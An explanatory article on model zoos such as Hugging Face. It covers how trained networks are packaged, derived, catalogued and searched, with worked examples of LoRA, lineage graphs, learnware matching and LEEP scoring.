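# Model zoos: how trained neural networks are catalogued, and how they can be reused safely

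## What is a model zoo, and what do people take from one?

A model zoo is a shared repository of trained neural networks that people can download. "Model hub" means much the same, though writers tend to reserve that name for large platforms that accept uploads from anyone.

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough for the purpose. Training a large network takes specialised chips, a great deal of data and weeks or months of computing. A model zoo lets people start from a network that another group has already trained. Some users run the downloaded network unchanged. Others modify it first, and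 many of them upload the modified version, so a zoo comes to hold families of related models.

### What a download contains

A network's architecture specifies which operations the network performs, in what order and at what size. *Reusing Deep Learning Models* (Davis, Jajal and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a graph of weighted operations, which are grouped into layers, then blocks, then larger parts. A typical network for images has a large "backbone" that extracts features and a small "head" that gives the final answer, such as which of ten diseases an X-ray shows. Most of the training goes into the backbone, so someone who needs a different answer from the same kind of picture can often keep the backbone and train only a new head.

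An architecture without weights computes nothing useful, and the two together make a pre-trained model. For a language model the downloaded folder usually holds a few more things:

- A configuration file, which is a short text listing such facts as the number of layers and their width.
- A tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The weights only work with the tokenizer from training. With a different one, the same model produces gibberish.
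- Loading code, which builds the network from the configuration and copies the weights into place. Usually a standard library does this, but some authors supply code of their own. That code then runs on the user's machine, which gives attackers an opening.
- A model card, the document in which the publisher describes the model's purpose, training, results and limits.

Davis and colleagues would add the authors' names, a licence, a version number, a test suite and a bill of materials (a list of the ingredients). Many publishers supply much less. Nothing forces them to supply more, because a model runs without its training data, its loss function (the formula that scored the network's errors during training) or any other record of how it was made.

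The weights are no substitute for such a record. If an ordinary program calculates drug doses, a programmer can check whether it refuses a dangerous dose by finding the line of source code that compares the dose with the limit. A neural network has no such line. Its weights file is a list of billions of numbers like 0.0132 and −0.0071. Each number helps process many unrelated inputs, and any one behaviour depends on a great many of them at once. Researchers can trace some behaviours to particular parts of a network, but their explanations are incomplete. In practice, people learn what a model does by running it and looking at the outputs, which covers only the inputs they think to try.

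Compiled software is also hard to read, but anyone who has the source code can check it by compiling the code again and comparing the two files. Davis and colleagues point out that this kind of check is harder for neural networks, because training is expensive and involves randomness, so a second run may not produce the same weights.

### One base model and its descendants

Suppose a company releases a general language model with 8 billion weights, and a hospital group wants a version that answers medical questions well.

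The hospital group could train the general model further on medical textbooks and on questions with good answers. Further training of an existing model on new data is called fine-tuning. The general model is then the base model, or parent, of the medical one. If fine-tuning can change all the weights, it produces a second full set of 8 billion numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 16 gigabytes, as much as the original.

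An adapter takes fewer resources because the group leaves the original weights alone and trains only a small set of added ones. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), works on the matrices, or tables of numbers, that make up the network's layers. In place of a matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the adapter adds 131,072 numbers for that matrix, or 0.8 percent as many as W holds. The adapter file is small enough to share easily, but it is useless without the base model it was made for.

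Next the group wants to run the model on a modest computer in a clinic. They can shrink it by quantisation, which stores each weight at lower precision. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 reduces the model from 16 gigabytes to about 4. Rounding changes the weights slightly, so the smaller model is not identical to the original, though it may be close enough.

Finally, a volunteer has fine-tuned the same base model to write plain German, and someone wants one model with both skills. Merging combines the weights of several models arithmetically to make a single model. The simplest way is to average each weight of the medical model with the corresponding weight of the German one. The two must have the same architecture, and averaging works best when they were fine-tuned from the same base model. Merging needs no further training, so people with little hardware can do it.

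The medical model is an expert, meaning a model or adapter specialised for one task or domain and intended for use alongside others. A router is the component that decides which experts handle a given input. The lineage of the clinic's 4-bit copy is the chain from the company's base model through the medical version to that copy. Its provenance is the evidence of who took each step and with what data. A user can have a claim about lineage on a model card with no provenance to support it.

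### From a wiki page to three million models

The phrase "model zoo" spread with Caffe, a deep learning framework from the University of California, Berkeley. From about 2014, the Caffe Model Zoo was essentially a wiki page. Researchers described their network in a set format, added a link, and chose where to store the weights file. Any Caffe user could contribute, but it was mostly specialists who exchanged files with each other.

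Google announced TensorFlow Hub in March 2018 for users of its framework, TensorFlow. It offered "modules", each of which combined a network and its weights with a standard description of inputs and outputs, so that a developer could load one with a single command. That made reuse much easier for people who had never read the research. But Google ran the site, and publishers needed its approval to appear there.

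Hugging Face lets anyone with an account publish a model on its Hub without an editor's approval. The company began in New York in 2016 with a chatbot app for teenagers, released its language models as open source, and turned into a platform after its programming library, Transformers, became popular. According to *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023), each model is stored in a Git repository. Git, the version-control system that programmers use for source code, lets several people change the model and keeps a history of their changes. Publishers can attach a model card and searchable tags.

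The Hub held a little over 380,000 models when Castaño and colleagues collected their data on 6 November 2023. By September 2026 it had more than 3 million, along with 500,000 datasets and over 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The number of models had grown roughly eightfold in under three years. However, the later figures come from the chief executive of the company buying the platform, and the number of models is a poor measure of variety because a 4-bit copy of a model can have its own entry. Still, no one could look through even a small part of a catalogue this size by hand.

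Nvidia, which has the largest share of the market for AI chips, signed an agreement on 2 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to stockholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention scheme, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*, which cites Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. In the same filing, Nvidia commits to letting people keep uploading and downloading the models they choose, and to supporting other makers' chips. Huang also writes that Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub, with more than 500 models, so the catalogue's owner would also be its biggest supplier.

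Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by early December 2026, and regulators still have to approve it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (4 December 2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the target. According to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters story in NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, US Justice Department officials had asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Stan (2026) covered the inquiry on 28 October in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Such questions are a normal part of merger review and may lead to nothing.

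### Three forms of reuse

A model zoo can supply anything from an idea to a finished product. Davis and colleagues distinguish three forms of reuse and relate them to older categories from software engineering.

In conceptual reuse, an engineer takes only the ideas from a research paper or prototype and builds the network again. The reason may be the original's licence, or that the original depends on TensorFlow while the engineer's company works in PyTorch, a rival framework. The engineer does not have to invent an architecture but still has to train the network. Training from scratch does mean that the engineer knows where the weights came from. Rebuilding a network also brings difficulties, because several implementations of one idea may be in circulation with no clear sign of which is faithful, some operations run only on certain hardware, and randomness in training makes it hard to tell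 a programming error from an unlucky run.

Adaptation reuse starts from somebody else's trained model and changes it. The hospital group's fine-tuning and its adapter are examples, as is distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one. Adaptation avoids most of the computing and data needed to train from scratch, because the base model has already learned the general part of the job. However, according to interviews that Davis and colleagues draw on, skilled engineers sometimes took months to find a good model and fine-tune it to acceptable performance.

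Deployment reuse applies when a model already does the required task and only has to run somewhere new, such as on a phone or a different make of chip. Engineers don't have to design or train a model, only convert it, commonly by translating it into a shared format such as ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) and then compiling it for the hardware. Research on ONNX converters has found two common symptoms of failure: the converter crashes, or it produces a model that runs but gives different outputs from the original. Wrong outputs would be much worse for the clinic, since a crash is at least easy to notice.

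One project can combine all of these. Davis and colleagues give the example of a team that builds its own decision-making component from published ideas, uses an existing feature extractor as the backbone, and converts the finished model for specialised hardware.

Davis and colleagues knew of no direct comparison between the engineering cost of building a model from scratch and that of reusing one. Reuse clearly saves money with a large language model, because few hospitals could pay for the original training. The saving is much less obvious with a small image classifier, since finding a suitable one can take months.

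Instead of downloading a model, the hospital could send its questions to a large commercial one over the internet. The paper argues that relying on a single powerful model gives control to whoever runs it, puts that company between the user and every response, and uses a great deal of energy. The energy argument depends on what the user would run instead. The argument about control seems stronger for a hospital, which may not want patients' details to leave the building. Huang also argues for open models, on the grounds that organisations can match the right model to each job without training every one from scratch, though he has an obvious interest in the matter.

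### Libraries of experts

People who can match models to jobs can also use several at once. A community-built library of experts is a collection of specialised models and adapters that many independent authors contribute and others can select from and combine. The hospital's assistant might use a cardiology adapter from a university, another on drug interactions from a small firm, and the volunteer's German adapter, all on the same base model. A router would choose among them for each question. No single author needs the money or knowledge to build the whole system. But the hospital may never have dealt with any of the authors, and none of them has seen all the parts.

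Ordinary software also depends on strangers' work, but a suspicious user can read open-source code or pay someone to read it. The hospital cannot do this with an adapter. According to Davis and colleagues, users are often unwilling or unable to check networks for attacks, so they have to trust what they download blindly. They add that there was no known way to confirm with high confidence that a model's makers had trained it as the documentation describes. Users of such a library therefore cannot directly inspect how its components were made or how they behave, and have to judge them by the publisher's claims, analysis of the files, and tests of the model's behaviour.

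## How are trained models classified, and how complete are the catalogues?

People classify trained models by structure (what a network consists of), by function (what it does) and by descent (which models it came from and how they were changed). Public hubs record these properties mainly as labels that uploaders write, so their catalogues have gaps wherever an uploader left something out.

*Model Lakes* (Pal, Bau and Miller, 2024) divides the subject in nearly the same way, representing a model as M = (D, A, f, θ, p). The training data D and training algorithm A make up the model's history, the architecture f and weights θ make up the intrinsic view, and the observable behaviour p is the extrinsic view. Every model has all five, but users rarely see them all. Someone who downloads an open model usually gets f and θ but little information about D. Someone who pays to use a commercial model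 over the internet sees only p.

### Structure, function and descent

A structural description starts with the architecture family. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of the input. Many image models are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the picture. Within a family, models differ in size, usually given as the number of weights, and in their components, such as a particular head or an adapter. An engineer needs these facts to work out whether a model will fit in memory and whether it can be merged with another, but can learn little from them about what the model is good for. For example, the hospital group's medical model and the volunteer's German model have the same structure because both were fine-tuned from the same base model.

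Function covers the task (such as summarising), the modality (text, images or sound) and the domain (such as medicine or law). On Hugging Face each model has at most one main task label, the `pipeline_tag`. Castaño and colleagues grouped the Hub's tags into five broad areas: language, computer vision, audio, multimodal models and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The list is slightly inconsistent, since reinforcement learning is a way of training and the other areas are defined by the kind of data. A single task label also describes general models poorly. A chat model may summarise, translate and write code, but its main task label will be only "text-generation".

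Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four relations between a model and its parent: finetune, adapter, quantized and merge. The uploader enters the parent's name in the `base_model` field, and the Hub infers the relation unless the uploader sets it.

When a catalogue gives models independent labels, users can combine them in any order. For example, a Hub user can search for text-generation models in German with a particular licence. A catalogue that arranged models in a tree, like folders on a disk, would have to choose one property for the top level. If modality came first and architecture second, transformers would be scattered across the text, image and audio branches.

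Research toolboxes use the same idea. Net2Brain, a toolbox for comparing artificial networks with recordings of brain activity, labels its models by training dataset, architecture, training method and visual task. According to Net2Brain's *Exploring the Toolbox*, researchers can search by one or more of these attributes, for instance to find object-detection models trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels cover only the models in the toolbox, so they are much easier to keep consistent than labels on a platform with millions of uploads.

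### The Model Atlas and the model lake

Independent labels work well for a model's structure and function, but less well for its descent, which is a relation between models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording descent in a graph, where each point is a model and lines connect models to those derived from them.

The Model Atlas is a directed acyclic graph G = (V, E). Each node in V is a model at a specific point in its training. Each edge (u, v) in E is a transformation of weights, such as fine-tuning or quantisation, that turned parent u into child v. "Directed" means that every edge runs from parent to child. The graph is also "acyclic", meaning that following the edges never leads back to the starting point, since a model cannot be its own ancestor.

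A node's attributes include the weights, measured traits such as accuracy and robustness, and metadata such as the creation date and licence. An edge's attributes include the type of transformation, the training data and the optimisation settings. With complete edge records, a user could trace every path back from a model and list all the datasets that influenced it.

Horwitz and colleagues mapped about 63,000 models in a preliminary atlas, using the parent models that uploaders had declared. They also measured depth, the number of steps from the original base model, for more than 314,000 models. Over 96 percent of vision models were one step from the base model, compared with 55 percent of language models, and more than 5 percent of language models were at least five steps away. Vision researchers seem to return to the newest base model each time, while language researchers often build on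 one another's versions. Of the quantised copies, 99.41 percent had no models derived from them.

Half of the models with children in the graph had fewer downloads than their descendants combined. A flawed base model could therefore affect many people who had never downloaded it. But these results describe only the documented part of the Hub, and the undocumented part may be structured differently.

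The "model lake" that Pal and colleagues propose takes its name from the data lake, a store that holds datasets in whatever format they arrived in. A model lake is a large, mixed collection of models and related data, and Hugging Face is an example. The proposal sets out four tasks that such a collection should support:

- Attribution: finding out what accounts for a given output, such as the training examples that influenced it most.
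- Versioning: working out whether one model came from another, and by what transformation.
- Search: finding a model that suits a task or resembles a known model.
- Benchmarking: measuring performance with a common scoring method. This includes building test collections with verified answers, so that researchers can check whether their search and versioning tools work.

The atlas could store the results of some of the lake tasks. Versioning would supply its edges, and benchmarking would supply many of its node attributes. Search would use both. Attribution requires information that even a complete atlas would lack. The atlas would show that a medical textbook was among the training data of one of a model's ancestors, but not whether the textbook led the model to recommend a particular dose.

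### A model with two parents

Suppose someone merges the hospital group's medical model with the volunteer's German model and then quantises the result for the clinic's computer. Call the base model B, the medical model M, the German model G, the merge X and the 4-bit copy Q.

| Classification | Entry for Q |
|---|---|
| Structure | Transformer, 8 billion weights at 4 bits each, about 4 gigabytes |
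| Function | Text generation, medicine, German and English |
| Descent | Quantised from X, which is a merge of M and G, both fine-tuned from B |

Net2Brain's labels would suit Q poorly even if the toolbox accepted language models, because merging is arithmetic on already trained weights and hardly counts as a training method. In a model lake, someone would ask which training documents led to an answer from Q (attribution), whether Q came from M and G (versioning), whether a German-speaking doctor could find it (search), and how many medical questions it gets right compared with X (benchmarking).

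The atlas has nodes V = {B, M, G, X, Q} and edges E = {(B, M), (B, G), (M, X), (G, X), (X, Q)}. In a strict family tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent, so five nodes would have four edges. This graph has five edges because X has two parents, M and G. It has no directed cycles, since every edge leads from an older model to a newer one.

A cataloguer who insisted on a tree could delete the edge from G to X. The clinic's copy would then look like a purely medical model. Anyone tracing Q's recorded ancestors would miss a ban on commercial use in the German model's licence, or a fault later found in its training data. The cataloguer could instead enter X twice, once under each parent. Model counts would then be too high, and a correction to one entry might never reach the other.

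*ModelTables* (2025) still describes the versioning task as reconstructing "directed model trees", although Pal and colleagues define it with a graph.

On Hugging Face, `base_model` can hold a list, so the page for a merged model X can list both of its parents, M and G. If someone merges and quantises on their own machine and uploads only the quantised version, Q, then Q's page would list M and G as parents, and a single relation would have to represent both steps. X should still have its own node in the atlas, even though no one can download it.

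Merges may be better documented than ordinary fine-tuned models. Horwitz and colleagues found that people make many merges with a few popular software libraries, which typically write the names of the parent models into the model card.

### What changes along the family lines

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed model families across the whole Hugging Face Hub, which then held 1.86 million models. They collected each model's metadata through Hugging Face's programming interface, downloaded every available model card, and used tags that begin with `base_model:` to link parent models to their children. One of the resulting trees starts with a Granite 3.1 language model by IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantised, and only two of the fine-tuned ones have children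 of their own. The deepest families span nearly 40 generations.

Laufer and colleagues borrow methods from genetics and treat a model's metadata as its DNA. They compared relatives using only fine-tuning links, excluding merges to keep the graph a tree, and adapters and quantised copies because these seldom have descendants. Models in the same family had more similar metadata than random pairs. More surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random changes would have produced the opposite pattern, so siblings must tend to change in the same direction. But the comparison covers metadata rather than weights, and two people who fine-tune with the same software may get many of the same tags, which could account for some of the resemblance.

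Licences changed in a consistent direction too. The child's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98 percent of 320,065 links, or about 48,000. Laufer and colleagues looked for the ordering of the 20 most common licences that best matched these changes, and the best one fitted 84 percent of them. If the changes had been random, no ordering could have fitted much more than half. The order mostly ran from restrictive and company-specific licences to more permissive ones.

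The licence for Gemma, Google's family of open models, for example, prohibits certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement. Children of Gemma models that changed licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Changing the label does not remove Google's conditions, so a user who relies on the child's label could break terms they have never seen. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness would produce much the same pattern, since people may pick the licence they use for everything else.

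In their language labels, child models list fewer languages than their parents and shift towards English. Over 75 percent of the models that list any language list English, and Chinese comes second at 4.4 percent. Laufer and colleagues read this as a sign of demand for English-language products. The labels don't show that the children lost their other languages, since a model fine-tuned on English questions may still answer in German, and its uploader may never have tested this.

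A parent's model card is roughly twice as long as its child's, and the average difference is about 5,000 characters. About 30 percent of derived models have cards that contain the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appear in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters but not in those of merges or quantised copies, so they probably come from fine-tuning software.

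### How much is missing

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, while at Google. On Hugging Face, a card is a text file that begins with a metadata header in a fixed format, followed by free text. The site takes labels such as the licence and the parent model from the header. *Building a model card*, part of Hugging Face's online course, recommends filling in as many sections as possible but tells publishers that cards "are not a requirement".

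According to Horwitz and colleagues, fewer than 30 percent of models on the Hub name a parent, fewer than 15 percent report accuracy and about 8 percent give licence details. They put the share of models without a card at "over 50%" in one passage of their paper and "over 60%" in two others. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67.04 percent of models, so about a third had none. They counted cards as short as 11 characters, which may explain part of the difference, because a study that ignored nearly empty files would find more models undocumented.

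At least 70 percent of models have no parent listed, but some of these were trained from scratch and so have no parent. The 8 percent figure for licences looks too low, unless it measures something narrower than a licence label. It would amount to about 150,000 of the 1.86 million models, yet Laufer and colleagues compared parent and child licences across more than twice that many links.

Counts from 2026 give a better picture of the models that people actually use. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, started from a snapshot of 2,942,466 models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, about 3 percent of the total. They ran a tool that turns each model's public information into a machine-readable inventory, and counted the fields it managed to fill:

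- Licence: 73.14 percent
- Datasets: 39.35 percent
- Technical limitations: 16.74 percent
- Safety risk assessment: 9.76 percent
- A meaningful description, as opposed to placeholder text: 0.22 percent

The lowest figures may reflect limits of the tool more than gaps in the model cards. The tool left seven fields, including intended use and performance metrics, empty for every model, although many Hugging Face cards discuss intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. The licence and dataset figures are probably more reliable, because uploaders enter both in the card's header.

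*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6 percent had a model card, 85.0 percent had an explicit licence and 75.2 percent had some safety content, though this was often just a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no test results. Within this group, the number of downloads had practically no relation to how much safety and governance information a card contained. The publisher mattered more, with Meta's and Google's cards using more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

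### What a self-declared label can support

A label is most useful when users can check it. They can easily check claims about a model's architecture, number of weights and numerical precision against its configuration file and weights. A task label can narrow a search from millions of models to thousands. It identifies the kind of input and output but not how well the model performs the task, and the few accuracy figures on the Hub come from the models' publishers.

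Labels that name a model's parent are harder to check, though they contain useful clues. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports a test on 2,055 derived models with known parents, using model cards stripped of the metadata header that holds the `base_model` field. A simple program that guessed the first model name in the remaining text was right for 54.2 percent of the models. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) describes a family graph built from several metadata sources, because any single field may be incomplete. Combining sources fills gaps, but most of the sources come from the same uploader, who can name the wrong parent in both the tag and the text, whether by mistake or dishonestly. This problem motivates research on tracing ancestry from the weights themselves.

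Labels that were correct when written can go out of date. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 source models and found that 1,612 of them had disappeared from the Hub. One was a widely used version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and its removal broke 3,038 references.

A parent label also leaves out most of what shapes a modern model. For example, a model can be influenced by another without inheriting its weights, by training on text the other model wrote, and the `base_model` field has no relation for this. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose such influences in a standard way. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traces these wider dependencies for seven recent models. It lists 409 upstream models, datasets and other items, up to eight steps back, for Olmo 3 Instruct, an unusually open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, but only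 17 for DR Tulu. These totals are minimums, because they depend on what developers published, and a model may appear to have few dependencies only because its developer disclosed little. *Model Maps* (2026) traces similar dependencies for 15 model families, using maps that the researchers drew by hand from technical reports, which is thorough but far too slow for a whole hub.

Licence labels are even weaker as legal evidence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,077 models that were used in published software and labelled with one of three common permissive licences. These licences allow almost any reuse, provided that copies include the licence text and copyright notice. Yet 95.8 percent of the models lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2 percent had both the text and a copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues argue that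 people who reuse such a model can't be sure they have permission, even if its label is permissive. Chae and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether copyright covers weights at all, since it protects human authorship. The courts have not settled this. A cautious company would still want the licence text in the model's folder and the licence terms of every model it was derived from.

Horwitz and colleagues think that requiring better documentation is "doomed to fail", because programmers have always agreed that documentation is good practice but rarely written it, and a new rule would do nothing for the millions of models already uploaded. They would rather have software infer the missing facts from the models themselves. However, their own finding about merging libraries suggests that some documentation can be produced with little effort if the tool that makes a model also records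 how. Similarly, Castaño and colleagues noticed that most of the few models that reported carbon emissions had been trained on Hugging Face's own machines, which add the figure automatically. A tool can record a parent model's name, a dataset's identifier and the training settings because it already has them, but a person has to test the clinic's model to find out that it gives bad advice about children's doses, and then document the problem.

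## How can a user find a model by what it does?

Most people who need a trained model look at download counts and read model cards. Both are easy to check, but a download count reflects what other people needed, and a card may be blank. Researchers have developed methods that compare the user's data with a model's training data, run the model on test inputs, or analyse its weights. These give better evidence of what a model does, though most require a lot of computation to apply to a whole hub.

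### How engineers choose

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people who had each uploaded between 4 and 2,500 models to Hugging Face. The interviewees described much the same routine. An engineer first decides whether any existing model could do the job, given limits on size, speed and licence. The engineer next chooses an architecture, and then a particular trained version of it. The engineer downloads a few candidates, fine-tunes them, compares them on the task and deploys the best.

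Popularity was the most useful of the ordinary signals, and most of the 12 took it as a sign that other people trusted a model. One said a model with many downloads "could be a good start point to try". But popular models were not always well documented. The ninth most downloaded model on the Hub, a version of the language model SpanBERT, had no model card despite 6.9 million downloads a month.

Ten of the 12 complained that details were missing, and nine that models didn't perform as their publishers claimed. Only one mentioned being unable to find a model. But Jiang and colleagues had approached the most prolific uploaders, who know the Hub well, and the Hub then held about 60,000 models, roughly a fiftieth of its present size. People also can't complain about missing a suitable model if they never learned it existed.

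### Searching the text

Hugging Face's search engine matches words in a model's documentation, so it misses a model that recognises peacocks unless the documentation mentions them. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and "peacock" is one of the 1,000 classes in its standard version. Tens of thousands of models on Hugging Face were trained on ImageNet, but when Horwitz and colleagues searched the site for "peacock", they got fewer than 100 results. Publishers who write "trained on ImageNet" have no reason to list all 1,000 classes, and many publishers write no documentation.

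*Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (Kahana, Nathan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million entries on the Hub. Some models had no card, and another 28.9 percent had a card that was empty or an unfilled template.

Hugging Face has also tried searching by meaning, in which a language model summarises each card and the search compares the summaries with the query. This helps when a card says "avian species" and the user types "birds", but not when the card is blank.

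Some of the missing information exists elsewhere, often in tables. *ModelTables* describes a collection of more than 90,000 tables about over 60,000 models, gathered from model cards, linked code repositories, and research papers. Such tables typically list a model's settings or its scores on several tests. The researchers used the collection to test how well search programs find related tables. They counted two tables as related if the papers behind them cited each other, if one model's card linked to the other's, or if the models shared training data. The best method's first result was related 66.5 percent of the time. A user could follow such links from a known medical model to others like it, though the related models may be worse.

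*HugSelect* (Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that draws on labels, capabilities extracted from model descriptions, and comments in community discussions about qualities such as speed and reliability. It scores each model on each of the user's requirements, multiplies each score by the requirement's importance, and adds up the results. The user can see why one model ranks above another and change how much each requirement counts. A chatbot that recommends models gives no such breakdown, and may recommend one that doesn't exist.

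In 44 test scenarios, HugSelect's top ten suggestions included 61 percent of the models that researchers had used in published studies, and 91 percent of the model families. Four commercial chatbots did about equally well. The test measures agreement with researchers' past choices, which may have followed popularity, so a better model that nobody had used would count as a mistake. The tool covers only 71,274 models with enough documentation to analyse, a little over 2 percent of the Hub.

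### Matching data with data

A publisher can use numbers to describe the data a model suits, instead of describing the model in words. Zhi-Hua Zhou of Nanjing University proposed this in 2016 under the name "learnware", meaning a trained model together with a specification. The semantic part of the specification covers the task, the field of application and the type of model. The statistical part summarises the training data, so that users can find models trained on data like their own.

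The usual statistical specification is a reduced kernel mean embedding. It relies on a kernel, a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two records are. A common choice gives 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. If a publisher has m training records x₁ to xₘ, the average similarity between them and any other point is high where the data are dense and low where they are sparse. This average acts as a map of the data, but to calculate it exactly one needs every record. The publisher therefore looks for a much smaller set of n points z₁ to zₙ, with weights β₁ to βₙ, that gives nearly the same map, by minimising:

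‖ (1/m) Σᵢ k(xᵢ, ·) − Σⱼ βⱼ k(zⱼ, ·) ‖²

The double bars denote the distance between the two maps. The points z can be artificial, so the publisher can share them without disclosing any patient's record.

A user summarises their own data in the same way, and the system looks for the model whose map is closest. Suppose patients are described only by age, and each summary is a single point with weight 1. Model A's point is at age 40, model B's is at 70, and the hospital's is at 50. With ages in decades and the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2), the hospital's similarity to A is 0.607 and to B is 0.135. The squared distance between two such maps is 2 minus twice the similarity, which gives 0.79 for A and 1.73 for B, so the system recommends A.

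If no single model fits, the system can look for a weighted mixture of several models' maps that is close to the user's map. A hospital with both young and old patients might then get two models and send each patient's data to the more suitable one.

The method assumes that a model works well on data like its training data, which isn't always true. In its basic form, the statistical specification also describes only the inputs. Two models trained on the same X-rays, one to detect fractures and the other pneumonia, would have identical statistical specifications, and only the semantic part could distinguish them. The specification also doesn't show whether a model's training went well. Only someone with the training data can create a specification, so a user who finds an undocumented model cannot write one for it. A dishonest publisher could attach a specification that makes the model look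 better than it is, just as they could list a false parent on a model card.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Model Reuse*, Da-Wei Zhou and Han-Jia Ye (2025) credit Beimingwu, a learnware system released in 2024, with making reuse quick and easy, but they give no accuracy figures for it. Both work at the university where the learnware idea originated. They list managing such a collection, pricing models and describing models while preserving privacy among the topics that need more research. Artificial points may therefore not solve the privacy problem for publishers of medical models.

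### Scoring candidates before fine-tuning

A user with some labelled examples can test models directly. The most reliable way is to fine-tune every candidate and compare the results, but this soon requires a lot of computation. A transferability score takes less computation and estimates how well a model will adapt to a new task.

LEEP (log expected empirical prediction), which Cuong Nguyen, Tal Hassner and colleagues proposed in 2020, works for classifiers and requires only one run of the model on each example. It uses the model's existing labels, even though they differ from the ones the user wants. If the user has n examples x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, the score is:

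LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ ln [ Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) · θ_z(xᵢ) ]

Here θ_z(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to its own label z for example xᵢ. P(y | z), which relates the model's labels to the user's, is the share of all the probability placed on z that came from examples whose correct label is y. The best possible score is 0, and worse models have more negative scores.

Suppose the hospital wants to detect tuberculosis and has a model that labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "healthy". It runs the model on four X-rays, two with tuberculosis and two without. The model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.8 for each tuberculosis X-ray and 0.2 for each of the others.

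The four probabilities for "pneumonia" add up to 2.0, of which 1.6 came from tuberculosis cases, so P(tuberculosis | pneumonia) is 0.8. Likewise, P(tuberculosis | healthy) is 0.2. For an X-ray with tuberculosis, the estimated probability of the correct answer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The X-rays without tuberculosis also give 0.68, so the LEEP score is ln 0.68, or about −0.39. A model that gave every X-ray the same answer would score ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the pneumonia model looks like the better starting point.

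Such scores can overrate or underrate a model. An image model with only two labels, "X-ray" and "photograph", would call all four images X-rays and score −0.69, the same as a useless model. Its backbone might still have learned features that would adapt very well to tuberculosis, but the score depends only on the final labels. Zhou and Ye describe other methods that avoid this problem by checking how well the user's classes separate in the model's internal features.

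A small sample can have the opposite effect and inflate the score. Suppose a model with 1,000 labels assigns each of the four X-rays, with complete confidence, to a different label ("fern", "radiator", "lace" and "zebra"). Each label corresponds to exactly one case, so every P(yᵢ | z) is 1 and the LEEP score is a perfect 0, even though the model may have learned nothing about lungs. More examples would expose the coincidence, because "fern" would turn up for both sick and healthy patients.

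Results also depend on how the user adapts the model. Zhou and Ye point out that transferability scores often don't account for this, and that a ranking that holds for simple fine-tuning may fail with more advanced methods. They add that large general models may produce nearly identical outputs on a few examples, which makes the models hard to rank.

LEEP also requires a lot of computation on a large hub, since running 1,000 X-rays through each of 3 million models would take 3 billion runs. It is therefore more useful for ranking a shortlist than for producing one.

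### Learning from the weights

A second network, trained to predict what a model does from its weights, might remove the need to run the model. Researchers call this weight-space learning. It is difficult because models have so many weights and because very different lists of weights can describe the same function.

A tiny network shows why. It takes one number, x, and has two hidden neurons. The first multiplies x by 2, the second multiplies it by −1, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is 3 times the first neuron's value plus 5 times the second's. If x is 2, the neurons give 4 and 0, so the output is 12. If x is −2, they give 0 and 2, so the output is 10.

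Swapping the two neurons, along with their connections, changes the weights from (2, −1, 3, 5) to (−1, 2, 5, 3). The first neuron now multiplies x by −1 and the second by 2, and the output is 5 times the first plus 3 times the second. The outputs for 2 and −2 are still 12 and 10, and they match for every other input too. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer with only ten hidden neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, all of which compute the same function. A program that compared weights position by position could easily treat two such models as unrelated.

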